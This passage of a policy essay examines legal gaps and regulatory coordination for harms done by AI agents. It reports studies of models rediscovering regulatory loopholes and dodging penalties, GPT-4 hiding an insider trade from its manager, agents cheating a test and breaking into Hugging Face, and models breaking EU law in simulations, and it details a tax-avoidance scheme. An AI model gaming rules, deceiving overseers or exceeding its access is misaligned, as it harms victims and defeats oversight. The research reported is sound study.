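Agents also affect many more strangers than office software does, because they are used to send emails, post and fill in forms. A contract often fills gaps between statutes, but strangers usually don't have one with the agent's operator. For example, the tenant whose insurance an agent cancelled could rely on her lease, but Scott Shambaugh had no contract with the operator of the agent that attacked him, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer.

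Small harms can add up without anyone having a reason to act. If a shop overcharges 200,000 customers by €12 each, it gains €2.4 million, but no customer has a good reason to hire a lawyer over €12. EU consumer associations can sue on behalf of all of them, but only if the shop has broken a law on a specific list. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* describes a harder version of the problem, in which acts that are harmless when people do them become damaging at an agent's speed and scale. Its example is large numbers of agents that learn to get around the controls against manipulating financial markets. A rule that applies to each act separately may not prohibit any of them.

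Borders mostly make enforcement harder. EU rules usually apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, but they exclude defamation and privacy, so national rules decide which law applies to those claims. Under a 2010 US statute, American courts refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as US law does or the victim would have won in the US too. A German programmer could therefore win a defamation case at home against an American operator and collect nothing. The internet created this problem, but agents can make it worse, because an agent can contact people in thirty countries in an afternoon without its operator choosing any of them.

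### The "legal attribution gap"

Blycha and colleagues, who proposed the registry of agents, describe much of this as a single "legal attribution gap". They argue that for every act of an agent, the law must be able to answer six questions:

- For whom did the agent act?
- Did it have authority?
- Did that person have the legal capacity to act?
- What rights and duties followed?
- Can anyone enforce them?
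- Who is liable for any harm?

In their view, the answers must come as fast as the agent acts and with evidence a court can use, but neither current law nor current technical standards can provide them.

Their main example is a payment between a bank's agent and the agent of a corporate customer. Each agent holds a digital credential proving that it may connect to the other company's systems. But neither agent can read the customer's limits on what its agent may order, or the credit agreement between the companies, because these are on paper or in separate systems. Suppose the customer allows its agent to order payments of up to $1 million, and the agent orders one of $3 million. The bank's agent sees a valid credential and pays, and the companies then argue about who bears the loss. The shopper whose agent spent €420 despite a €300 limit has the same problem on a smaller scale.

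There is good evidence that businesses worry about these gaps. Blycha and colleagues cite reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts, and that the Asia-Pacific payments industry has no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. They also quote Anthropic's statement to investors, in its filing to go public, that it is "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions could bind its user.

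But the concept is less general than the paper suggests. Attribution is the main obstacle in only one of the seven cases, that of Shambaugh, who doesn't know the operator's name. The 70-year-old knows which shop overcharged her, and OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its own. A perfect registry would confirm these facts without changing either outcome, because the obstacles are the rules on age discrimination in her case and on intent in OpenAI's. The six questions include enforceability and liability, but a better record of who did what wouldn't give people legal rights they don't already have.

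The demand for speed is also too broad. Courts decide who caused a car crash months or years later, and the victim still gets compensation. Speed matters when someone could have stopped the act or when the money can't be recovered, as with a payment to a fraudster. Blycha and colleagues have a reason to describe the problem broadly, since they are proposing a technical system to solve it. They are still running simulations to measure how much harm the system prevents.

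Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about existing tools. An agent usually reaches a shop or bank through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests. If the bank's API refused orders above $1 million from that customer, the dispute over the $3 million would never arise. This approach works well when two companies have designed their systems to deal with each other, but it does little for Hugging Face, since the agents got in by a route that nobody had offered them. Desai and Riedl also find that developers have neglected loyalty to the principal, a duty of human agents, and want developers to train it into software. That could help the shopper whose agent prefers the pushchair that pays a commission.

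### Falling into a gap and exploiting one

Exploiting a gap means choosing an act because the law doesn't reach it. In most of the cases, nobody was trying to do that. The office agent hid the job offer because of a fault, and it would have done the same in France, where the woman might have had a claim.

People have always looked for gaps in laws. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) catalogues ways companies might get around the EU AI Act. It calls this "avoision", a blend of lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It also discusses earlier work on whether companies could misuse the Act's research exemption. A shop whose agent reacts to slow typing without estimating anyone's age does something similar.

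A person may ask an agent to find a loophole for such a scheme, or the agent may find one without being asked because it helps complete its task. The difference matters for liability because a court can examine the purpose of someone who asked for a loophole, while a company whose agent found one unprompted can say that nobody there intended to exploit it.

Whether that excuse works depends on how legislators drafted the rule. The lack of any human purpose helps a defendant under US hacking law but counts against a taxpayer under the "economic substance" rule in US tax law. A transaction covered by that rule counts for tax only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's position apart from tax and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax. A company that had no purpose, because its agent arranged everything, would fail that test.

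### When people ask for a loophole

In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) tested whether models could find serious flaws in legislation. They borrowed the name from computer security, where a zero-day is a weakness the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A legal zero-day must be a new discovery that takes effect without a court case, disrupts government or society, and takes weeks or months to repair. Their example is Australia's 2017 crisis, when members of parliament discovered they held a second citizenship, which the constitution forbids. The crisis fits the definition only partly, because two senators resigned at once but the deputy prime minister kept his seat until the High Court ruled against him.

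For the test, lawyers spent 3 to 10 hours on each puzzle, changing a few words of a real statute so that it looked normal but no longer worked. In one puzzle, slightly narrower definitions left out conduct that everyone would expect to be illegal. The researchers told six models to act as reviewers of legislation and find the critical failures. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted flaw 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points, so its true rate could be close to zero. The models are now more than a year old. The puzzles were easier than real law because the lawyers had cut the statutes down to the relevant parts, but harder because they accepted only one answer.

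Models did better on tax, where a strategy can succeed in more than one way. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) collected 36 known schemes for reducing US tax, mostly from a public list kept by the tax authority. For each scheme, they gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, as would 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5.

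One of o1-preview's strategies, which appears to be new, uses a shared investment fund and two bets, one of which must lose what the other gains. In an invented example, a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund and each bet moves by $1 million. The fund sells the losing bet first, and $900,000 of the loss goes on her tax return. Other investors then put in money until her share falls to 10%. The fund sells the winning bet later in the same year, and she reports $100,000 of the gain. She has a net loss of $800,000 for tax purposes, although the two bets cancelled out. The tax authority might well challenge this under the economic substance rule, but an adviser would have to take the scheme seriously.

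The models were much worse at recognising schemes that don't work. The researchers altered one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that the scheme would certainly fail. OpenAI's o3 still called 12 of the altered schemes viable, and Claude Sonnet 4 called 20 viable. A taxpayer who relied on such advice could be penalised. So with 2025 models, finding loopholes still required an expert to reject the schemes that wouldn't work.

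Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, avoided some of these errors by translating tax rules into code and simulating what taxpayers could do under them. Their prototype exposed a loophole in a worked example, but language models weren't good enough at translating the rules.

Someone could also use agents to exploit weak enforcement. *LegalSim* (2025) simulates lawsuits between AI agents and warns that the agents can find procedural tactics that are legal but harmful, turning gaps in procedure into "cost and delay weapons". Even without a gap in the law, a company with such an agent could make a good claim too expensive to pursue, which would be especially effective against someone who has lost €1,400.

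### When nobody asks

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models find loopholes without being asked to. The researchers built 72 simulated sets of rules, 32 of them from real regulations with loopholes that the authorities had later closed. One of these loopholes was the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its liability to injured people into a new subsidiary that then files for bankruptcy. The researchers removed the corrections and trained a model, Qwen3-30B, to score as many points as possible under the old rules.

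In each round the model proposed plans, and a second model worked out what the plans would achieve and awarded points. When a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and any later plan that broke the rule scored zero. The instructions never mentioned loopholes. In an airline example, the traveller earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The model recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller who wants to reach a stopover city buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. It also advised taking only hand luggage and keeping frequent flyer accounts separate. This plan matched nine of the ten corrections the researchers had removed.

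Across the 32 real sets of rules, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the corrected loopholes, while four other models rediscovered between 46% and 52%. Multiplying the penalties in the rules by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly reduced the total number found. Models often refused when researchers openly asked for loopholes, but almost never when the task was only to score well. When asked to review its own plans, the trained model flagged 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

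Training explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. The same model without the training found 54% of the loopholes when given as many attempts. On 20 invented worlds with planted loopholes, the untrained model did better than the trained one, with 61% against 52%. So the tendency was mostly there already, and pursuing a high score was enough to bring it out. Some of the plans may also have come from memory, because travel websites often discuss hidden-city tickets, but memory is a less likely explanation for the results in the invented worlds.

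The setup also pushed the model towards loopholes, because it closed each one the model used and rewarded the model more for beating its previous record. A company that rewards an agent for lower costs and updates its compliance rules after every complaint would create similar pressure. But the rules were simplified, and the models wrote plans rather than acting with real tools. The results show that models can find loopholes, but not how often agents do so in practice.

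Several other tests put agents in simulated businesses or workplaces, but they measured whether agents break the law. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration in which GPT-4, playing a trader at an investment firm, bought shares on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Insider trading is illegal, so the demonstration didn't test whether agents exploit gaps between laws.

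Aithos' *Leading AI models are consistently breaking the law* describes a larger test, in which a model worked in a simulated office with email, customer records and calendars. A second AI played the user and arranged each task so that the model could complete it only by breaking the GDPR or the EU AI Act. In more than 3,000 runs with 12 models, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke the law 46% of the time. Mitchell's (2026) *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* reports that some models did so in up to 93% of the scenarios. Three AI judges decided what counted as a breach, and experts spent more than 50 hours reviewing the results, or roughly a minute per run. The figures measure how models behave when the task and the law conflict, and ordinary office work will usually be less extreme.

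*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) also tests agents on tasks that conflict with legal rules, and criticises benchmarks that reward success alone. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) is closer to everyday use because its requests are harmless and don't require the agent to break EU law. It found that models were still not legally reliable enough. However, it covered only single steps and had to discard many runs in which the model never used the necessary tool.

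OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, but according to METR's Chris Painter, they were trying to beat the rules of a test. On that account, they didn't choose their target to take advantage of the intent requirement in hacking law, though OpenAI may benefit from it.

| Evidence | Did someone ask for a loophole? | Whose rules? | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadler and Sherburn | Yes | Real statutes with planted flaws | Looked for a gap |
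| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | Yes | Real US tax law | Looked for a gap |
| Liu and colleagues | No, but it earned points | Simplified or invented regulations | Used gaps |
| Aithos | No | Real EU law in a simulated office | Broke the law |
| Hugging Face break-in | No | A developer's test | Cheated, and entered a real company's systems |

The evidence here includes no documented case of a deployed agent exploiting a gap between real laws by itself. Current models are much stronger than most of those tested, and exploiting a real regulation may not be much harder than exploiting a simulated one. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, expects AI to find weaknesses in "all sorts of other systems of rules", as it now does in large numbers in software. That is plausible, but software is easier to attack in one respect, because an agent can run an exploit and see at once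 whether it works, while a legal argument may wait years for a judge to rule on it.

### Agents designed to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build agents to refuse illegal acts, even when the user orders them. They would require this at least in high-stakes settings such as government, where officials' legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. Their proposal relies on the ability of language models to read statutes and judgments, whereas earlier writers imagined translating a few laws into code. It would also impose legal duties directly on the agent, much as the law does on a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law of human agents, who must obey the law whatever their principal wants, because otherwise a principal could profit from harm by delegating it.

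The proposal would help most with the break-in. An agent that refused to do anything that would be a crime for a person would have stayed out of the Medicare portal, and nobody would have to prove what OpenAI intended. It would also help with the insider trade and the conflicts in the Aithos test.

A requirement that AI agents obey the law is harder to apply when the law is uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent act on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide. Such predictions can be difficult, as *Pintarich* shows, where one of the three judges dissented. Many rules that bind governments also never reach a court, so the agent would have little to base a prediction on.

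O'Keefe and colleagues add that the agent mustn't count on bribing a judge or hiding evidence, since these affect the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. Nor should it count on a victim's difficulty in proving a claim. A hiring agent could correctly predict that a court would find no discrimination at one small employer, because 40 applications provide very little evidence. If the agent treated that prediction as permission, it could discriminate wherever the law was weakly enforced.

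Strict obedience to the law can also do harm. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns that agents might enforce rules more rigidly than legislators intended. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime and so refuse men's requests more often than women's, which could itself be unlawful discrimination.

In a true gap, following the law does not help an agent decide what to do. In most EU countries, a law-following sales agent could charge the 70-year-old €112 without breaking equality law, provided the shop gave the required notice and profiled her lawfully. The office agent could also obey every law and still lose the job offer.

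The workshop also discussed whether agents should follow the words of a law or its purpose. Following the purpose would sometimes help. For example, it might lead an agent to keep a worker's psychiatric history private when the wording of Australia's exemption for employee records might lead it to share that history. But it doesn't help when legislators disagreed or deliberately left a matter out, as they did with purely financial loss in the Product Liability Directive.

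Part of the appeal of law-following AI is that elected legislators made the rules, whereas a company chooses the values it trains into a model. That advantage disappears in a gap, where nobody has enacted a rule and the agent has to rely on its developer's values or its user's instructions.

Obedience combined with a strong incentive could even push agents towards gaps. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a plan scored nothing if it broke one of the added rules, which gave the model a strong reason to obey them. It kept finding new loopholes, and in longer runs some of its plans used the language of the new rules but kept the original scheme.

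## How overlapping laws and regulators can be coordinated

Coordination can help when a law already covers the harm but each authority expects another to act, or when one authority has the power to act and another has the evidence. It can't help the German employee whose office agent hid a job offer, because German law gives her no claim for purely financial loss and regulators can't create one.

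In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the American law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that legislatures will go on giving several agencies power over the same problem, so coordinating the agencies is often more realistic than merging them. The tools they compared range from a duty to consult another agency to rules that agencies write together. In one of their examples, one US agency regulated cars' fuel economy and another regulated their greenhouse gas emissions. These responsibilities overlapped because a car that burns less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide. Under pressure from the White House, the agencies issued matching standards in 2010, so carmakers could design a single fleet that met both. Buzbee's comparison with a shared pasture suggests that without such pressure, agencies will coordinate too little, because each spends its own staff time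 while the others share the benefit.

### Duties to consult and to share documents

In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, banned Facebook from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. It reasoned that Facebook had abused its market power, partly by breaking the GDPR, which other authorities enforce. The company, now called Meta, sued, claiming that the Bundeskartellamt had exceeded its authority, according to heise online's *Cartel Office*.

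In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of market power. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) reproduces the ruling in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*. It requires the competition authority to cooperate with data protection authorities as follows:

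- If a data protection authority has already decided about the same or similar terms of use, the competition authority can't depart from that decision.
- If the scope of such a decision is doubtful, or a data protection authority is still investigating, the competition authority must consult it. The same applies if nobody has investigated and the competition authority suspects a breach.
- If the data protection authority doesn't object or doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue.

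A data protection authority can't block the case by failing to answer within a reasonable time, although the Court didn't say how long that is. This rule is valuable because gaps in enforcement persist when every authority waits for another.

The Court based the duty on the general principle of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties, so a consumer authority could probably rely on the same reasoning. If a consumer authority were investigating the shop that charged a 70-year-old €112 and suspected that the profiling behind the price broke the GDPR, it could ask the data protection authority, wait for an answer, and then include any breach in its own case. Parona (2024), in *Addressing the Interplay Between Competition Law and Data Protection Law*, describes the judgment as a shift from treating the two fields as separate to treating them as complementary.

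Some lawyers worry that regulators will use such rulings to stretch their powers. A competition authority still can't go looking for GDPR breaches that have nothing to do with market power. But the Court allowed the kind of finding the Bundeskartellamt had made, and noted that the Bundeskartellamt had contacted the data protection authorities, which had not objected. That is hard to reconcile with Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Getting Clued into the Interplay between Data Protection Regulation and Competition Law* (2023), which reads the judgment as an implicit reprimand to the Bundeskartellamt for overstretching.

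The case ended in October 2024, more than five and a half years after the ban. Meta withdrew its remaining appeal and agreed to measures that give users "significantly improved options" for controlling how their data is combined, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024). Much of the delay came from litigation over whether the Bundeskartellamt had the power to act. The next authority to bring such a case should be able to avoid that dispute.

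Article 77 of the EU AI Act deals with a different obstacle, a lack of evidence. As adopted in 2024, it lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation that companies must keep about high-risk systems. If the documents don't settle whether a company has broken the law, the rights authority can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, to organise a technical test of the system. The *Mobley* applicants have no comparable way to test Workday's software. Nobody has much experience with Article 77 yet, because the duties to produce most of this documentation don't start until December 2027. Using it will also cost money, because equality bodies will need people who can understand the documentation.

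### Regulators that meet regularly

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition and consumers, privacy, communications and financial services. *The Future of Agentic AI* (DRCF, 2026) gives the example of a shop's AI assistant, which could concern all four at once because it might mishandle personal data, mislead customers, break financial rules and expose people to harmful content. The four regulators agree that existing law applies to agents, and that a company remains responsible for complying even if its agent acts with some autonomy.

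That agreement should make it harder for a company to argue that no regulator is in charge of agents. But the paper is explicitly not a statement of policy, and it doesn't specify which regulator would lead if the shop's assistant went wrong. The next steps that the law firm Reed Smith (2026) lists for the forum are all studies rather than investigations, covering future interfaces, consumer robots, and how people experience new technology in the near term.

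The better evidence of results comes from two of the forum's members working together directly. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which track people across websites, from its Chrome browser. The privacy regulator wanted less tracking, while the competition authority feared that the change would strengthen Google's own advertising business. Acting separately, they might have pushed Google in opposite directions, but the competition authority consulted the privacy regulator and in February 2022 accepted binding commitments from Google on how it would make the change. Google later abandoned the plan, and the authority released it from the commitments in October 2025. The cooperation prevented a conflict between the regulators but did not lead to less tracking.

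The forum also ran a one-year pilot from April 2024 in which companies could put a question to all four regulators at once and get a joint informal answer. Such a service mainly helps companies that want to comply. A victim who doesn't know where to complain would benefit from something similar, such as a rule requiring the first regulator she contacts to pass on her complaint and tell her who is handling it.

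Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, isn't in the forum, and neither is any ombudsman who handles complaints about public authorities. Australia's equivalent forum also has four members, covering competition, privacy, media and online safety, but no discrimination regulator. Both forums therefore include the authorities most likely to notice a misleading shopping agent but lack the one most likely to notice a biased hiring agent.

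### Joint guidance

Guidance is useful when two laws apply and it is unclear how they fit together. Nannini and colleagues point out that a hiring agent, for example, comes under both the AI Act's high-risk rules and Article 22 of the GDPR. Both laws cover human involvement, but for different purposes.

Suppose an employer assigns a recruiter to oversee the agent, as the AI Act will require. The employer might then argue that the agent's decisions are no longer solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. If that argument succeeded, the applicant could still ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, but she would lose her Article 22 right to contest the result. Guidance could prevent this by stating that oversight counts as human involvement only if the recruiter has the time, information and authority to change individual results.

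In October 2025, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, published draft joint guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. They said they were also working on joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act. Those guidelines should address agents specifically. The Commission's AI Act help desk has confirmed that the Act's risk categories apply to agents much as they do to other AI systems, but the Commission still calls its thinking on agents "preliminary", according to Reed Smith.

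Regulators can issue guidance more easily than legislatures can pass laws, and they can update it as AI agents change. However, courts don't have to follow guidance, so a company that relied on it in good faith could still lose a case, and so could a victim. Guidance also can't fill a gap where no law applies. If it told shops to treat customers of all ages equally, a shop could answer that no EU equality law requires it to.

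### One report for several regulators

A company may have to report the same computer incident under several laws, each with its own form and deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online entry point for these reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the entry point. A company would submit one report, and the system would pass the relevant parts to each authority. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many".

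The member states have rejected this design. Several objected that the system would be complex and could endanger national security and information systems, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The security worry is reasonable, because a database of recent break-ins across Europe would be an attractive target. In October 2026 the governments agreed to replace the single entry point with one in each country, plus an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). They also want more uniform rules for notifications, including cross-border ones, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, which it did not yet have in late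 October.

A company group with subsidiaries in five countries, each of which has to report under three laws, would file 15 reports under separate systems. If each entry point worked as intended, the group would instead file five reports through national entry points or one through the Commission's.

Neither version would do much about harm from agents unless it covered the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six sets of rules in the Commission's proposal, including the GDPR and several cybersecurity laws, but not the AI Act. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, proposes adding it, which would help victims as well as companies. An agent that leaks health data may cause both a personal data breach and a serious incident under the AI Act, and the two authorities should work from the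 same facts.

The AI Act already requires market surveillance authorities to inform the rights authorities that can use Article 77 when a developer reports that its high-risk system has led to a breach of fundamental rights law. This is useful, but shared reporting only distributes what companies report, and simplifying the rules can reduce how much they report. The Commission also proposed requiring companies to report a personal data breach to the regulator only if it poses a high risk to people, and giving them 96 hours instead of 72. A shared portal for regulators also wouldn't have alerted Services Australia to the Medicare break-in.

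### When a breach of one law counts under another

Legislators can also let a breach of one law support a claim under another. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon without getting customers' consent to process their health data. A competing pharmacist sued him for unfair competition. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR allows countries to let competitors bring such claims. A competitor with money and a motive can therefore go to court even if the regulator is busy and the customers never notice the breach.

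A link like this helps most when enforcement fails, but it can also be abused. Some German companies and lawyers had made a business of charging competitors for warning letters about trivial breaches. Since December 2020, German law has barred competitors from charging for letters about data protection breaches by firms with fewer than 250 employees.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would create a similar link within consumer law. Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of the act's new duties would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. If a shopping agent concealed a commission, for example, the consumer authority wouldn't have to prove separately that this was likely to change the customer's decision. The AI Act also added itself to the list of laws under which consumer associations can sue on behalf of many people, although a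 job applicant may not count as a consumer.

EU law has a general clause for conduct that no specific rule mentions. Under this clause, a commercial practice is unfair if it falls short of the care expected of a professional and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. The Commission's explanatory memorandum to the Digital Fairness Act describes this body of law as a "general safety net" for unfair commercial practices. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, used it this way against Volkswagen. The authority fined the company €5 million in 2016 for selling 700,000 vehicles in Italy with devices that falsified emissions measurements, according to Agence Europe's *Ne bis in idem principle applies to Volkswagen compensation proceedings*. Emissions limits are in other legislation, but consumer law applied because buyers were misled.

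The safety net covers only what traders do to consumers. Of the seven cases, it could apply to the shopping agent and the sales agent, but not to the hiring tool, the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the break-ins, the tax letter or the hidden job offer. Even the higher price isn't necessarily unfair if the shop discloses that it personalised the price. A clause that covered all five regimes would close more gaps, but companies would find it very hard to predict what it prohibited. That uncertainty is tolerable if the penalty is an order to stop, but much less so if it is a fine of several per cent of turnover.

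### One enforcer for the largest cases

The European Commission currently helps national consumer authorities coordinate their cases but can't enforce the rules itself, as Xinhua notes. Companies that sell across the EU therefore face some active authorities and some passive ones, according to Euroconsumers' *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026). Consumer organisations that send evidence to the network have no right to learn what happens to it. Euroconsumers, itself a group of such organisations, says that others can exploit this lack of information to obstruct private lawsuits.

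Together with the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission proposed a new Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation. It would let the Commission investigate large cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) adds that national authorities would get timelines for the main steps in joint cases, and that non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU. The representative requirement would matter if a shopping agent's provider had no European office.

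The two proposals depend on each other. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, but the present law on unfair practices is a directive, which 27 countries have each written into their own statutes. The EU would have to replace it with a regulation before the Commission could enforce it centrally, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes this as the main reason for the change.

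Central enforcement suits an agent that treats people the same way in every country. A small authority would not have to take on one of the world's largest companies, and it would be clear who was responsible for the case. But the present regulation counts an infringement as having a "Union dimension" only if it affects at least two-thirds of the member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the Commission's power keeps a similar threshold, Germany and Austria will still have to handle the case of a shop that overcharges pensioners in those two countries.

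The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that central enforcement can be slow. It opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, partly for selling check marks that misled users about which accounts it had verified. A single enforcer can also decide not to act, for political reasons or because it lacks staff. National authorities should therefore keep the power to open a case if the Commission doesn't.

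### Double punishment and other costs

If two laws cover the same conduct, two authorities may want to fine the company responsible. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether both can. In 2010 Belgium's postal company, bpost, changed its discounts so that firms bundling mail for several senders no longer got a discount on the combined volume. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million for discrimination in July 2011. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it almost €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts, after taking the first fine into account. A court later annulled the first fine because it found no discrimination, and bpost argued that it couldn't be punished again for conduct a court had cleared it of.

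The EU Charter prohibits trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the offence is the same if the facts are the same, even when one law protects postal customers and the other protects competition. The Court's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022) summarises the conditions under which a second case can still be lawful. Clear rules must make it predictable that both authorities may act and that they will coordinate. The authorities must also coordinate in practice, act close together in time, and keep the total penalty in proportion to the offence.

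The rule against double punishment is a better argument for coordinating regulators than for avoiding overlapping laws. If a consumer authority waits years after a privacy fine to open a case on the same facts, it risks losing that case. If it works alongside the privacy regulator, its fine will probably stand. The rule applies only to penalties that are criminal in nature, which include many large regulatory fines, and it doesn't stop victims from claiming compensation.

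Volkswagen paid €1 billion in Germany in 2018 over its emissions scandal and argued that the ban on double punishment required Italy to drop a €5 million fine over the same scandal. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the ban also covers fines for unfair commercial practices, and that a later decision can block an earlier one if the later one becomes final first (*The principle ne bis in idem applies to penalties*, 2023). Italy's highest administrative court nevertheless upheld the fine in March 2024, mainly because it found that the German and Italian cases did not concern the same facts, according to Climate Case Chart's *Italian Competition Authority v. Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft and Volkswagen Group Italia S.p.A*. It took more than seven years to settle whether the fine could stand.

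Companies also object, with some reason, to the cost of complying with so many laws. Nannini and colleagues map the AI Act together with eight other EU instruments and propose twelve steps for complying with them. The retail groups quoted by EUbusiness want the Digital Fairness Act to avoid new burdens on businesses that already comply. But one of those groups, EuroCommerce (2026), asks for better collaboration "across enforcement domains" because its members compete with sellers from outside the EU that ignore the rules. Shared reporting and joint guidance reduce costs for honest companies. Consultation and links between laws mostly raise those costs, but by less than a second, uncoordinated investigation would.

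Coordination can also blur responsibility, which is harder to avoid. If four regulators sign a joint statement and the harm continues, each can say that another should have acted. Robodebt continued for years while a tribunal, an ombudsman and a privacy regulator each saw part of it. Requiring every regulator to agree before any can act would be worse, since one could then block the rest. A better approach would be to publicly name a lead authority for each case within a fixed period, and let another take over if the first does nothing.

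### Coordination and conflict in the United States

In April 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement on automated systems. They said that existing law applied to these systems as it did to other practices, and promised to use their powers against discrimination.

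In August 2023, after the joint statement, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit. According to the EEOC, the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 applicants. The statement didn't prompt the lawsuit, which the EEOC had filed in 2022. The EEOC's support for Mobley in 2024 is closer to what the agencies promised in the statement.

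The statement was not binding, and the Trump administration has since dropped much of the policy behind it, including the pursuit of disparate impact cases. In the EU, by contrast, the duty to cooperate described in *Meta* comes from the treaties, so a new German government couldn't repeal it, and a company can go to court if an authority ignores it.

States have passed their own AI laws, and the federal government has tried to block those laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination in particular. An executive order can't override a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress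 to do that.

The argument for federal pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law, is that a small developer can't easily comply with fifty different statutes. That supports having one national rule, but if Congress displaced the state laws without enacting its own protection, it would repeat Australia's mistake with employee records. The EU's 2026 amendment on AI in machinery is a safer model for a pre-emption clause because it limits duties only where other legislation protects people at least as well.

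Older state discrimination laws are better protected from federal preemption than the new AI statutes. Title VII, for example, preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. The *Mobley* applicants' claims under California's general employment statute are therefore less vulnerable to preemption than claims under an AI-specific law would be.

### The hiring case with every tool in place

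Suppose it is January 2028 and the proposals above have become law in a form that includes the AI Act in shared reporting. In an EU country, a hiring agent used by fifty employers rejects a 58-year-old woman within an hour of her application.

| Tool | What it offers her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consult | The equality body and the privacy regulator can work from the same findings | Neither has to open a case |
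| Article 77 | Documentation and possibly a technical test | The results go to the equality body, not to her |
| Joint guidance | A clearer answer on whether a recruiter's approval counts as human involvement | It doesn't bind the court |
| Shared reporting | The equality body hears of a breach that the developer reports | The developer may never look for one |
| Links between laws | A missing bias test may help her shift the burden of proof | Breaking the AI Act doesn't automatically count as discrimination |
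| Central consumer enforcement | Nothing, because she wasn't buying anything | – |

The technical test is the most promising of these because it could avoid the small-sample problem that a single applicant faces. The authorities could write 1,000 invented CVs, each in a younger and an older version that differ only in signs of age, and submit them all to the agent without employers having to hand over anything. If the agent passed 45% of the younger versions and 30% of the older ones, the *z*-score would be about 7, as high as pooling the records of all fifty employers would give.

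But the test would show only how the agent behaves with the settings the authorities chose. Employers may have set it up differently, and one may have added a rule that cancels the bias or makes it worse. To find out what happened to real applicants, someone would still have to combine the fifty employers' records. The logs that employers must keep under the AI Act arguably count as documentation under Article 77, but the Act doesn't require the logs to record anyone's age, and it doesn't make any authority responsible for pooling them.

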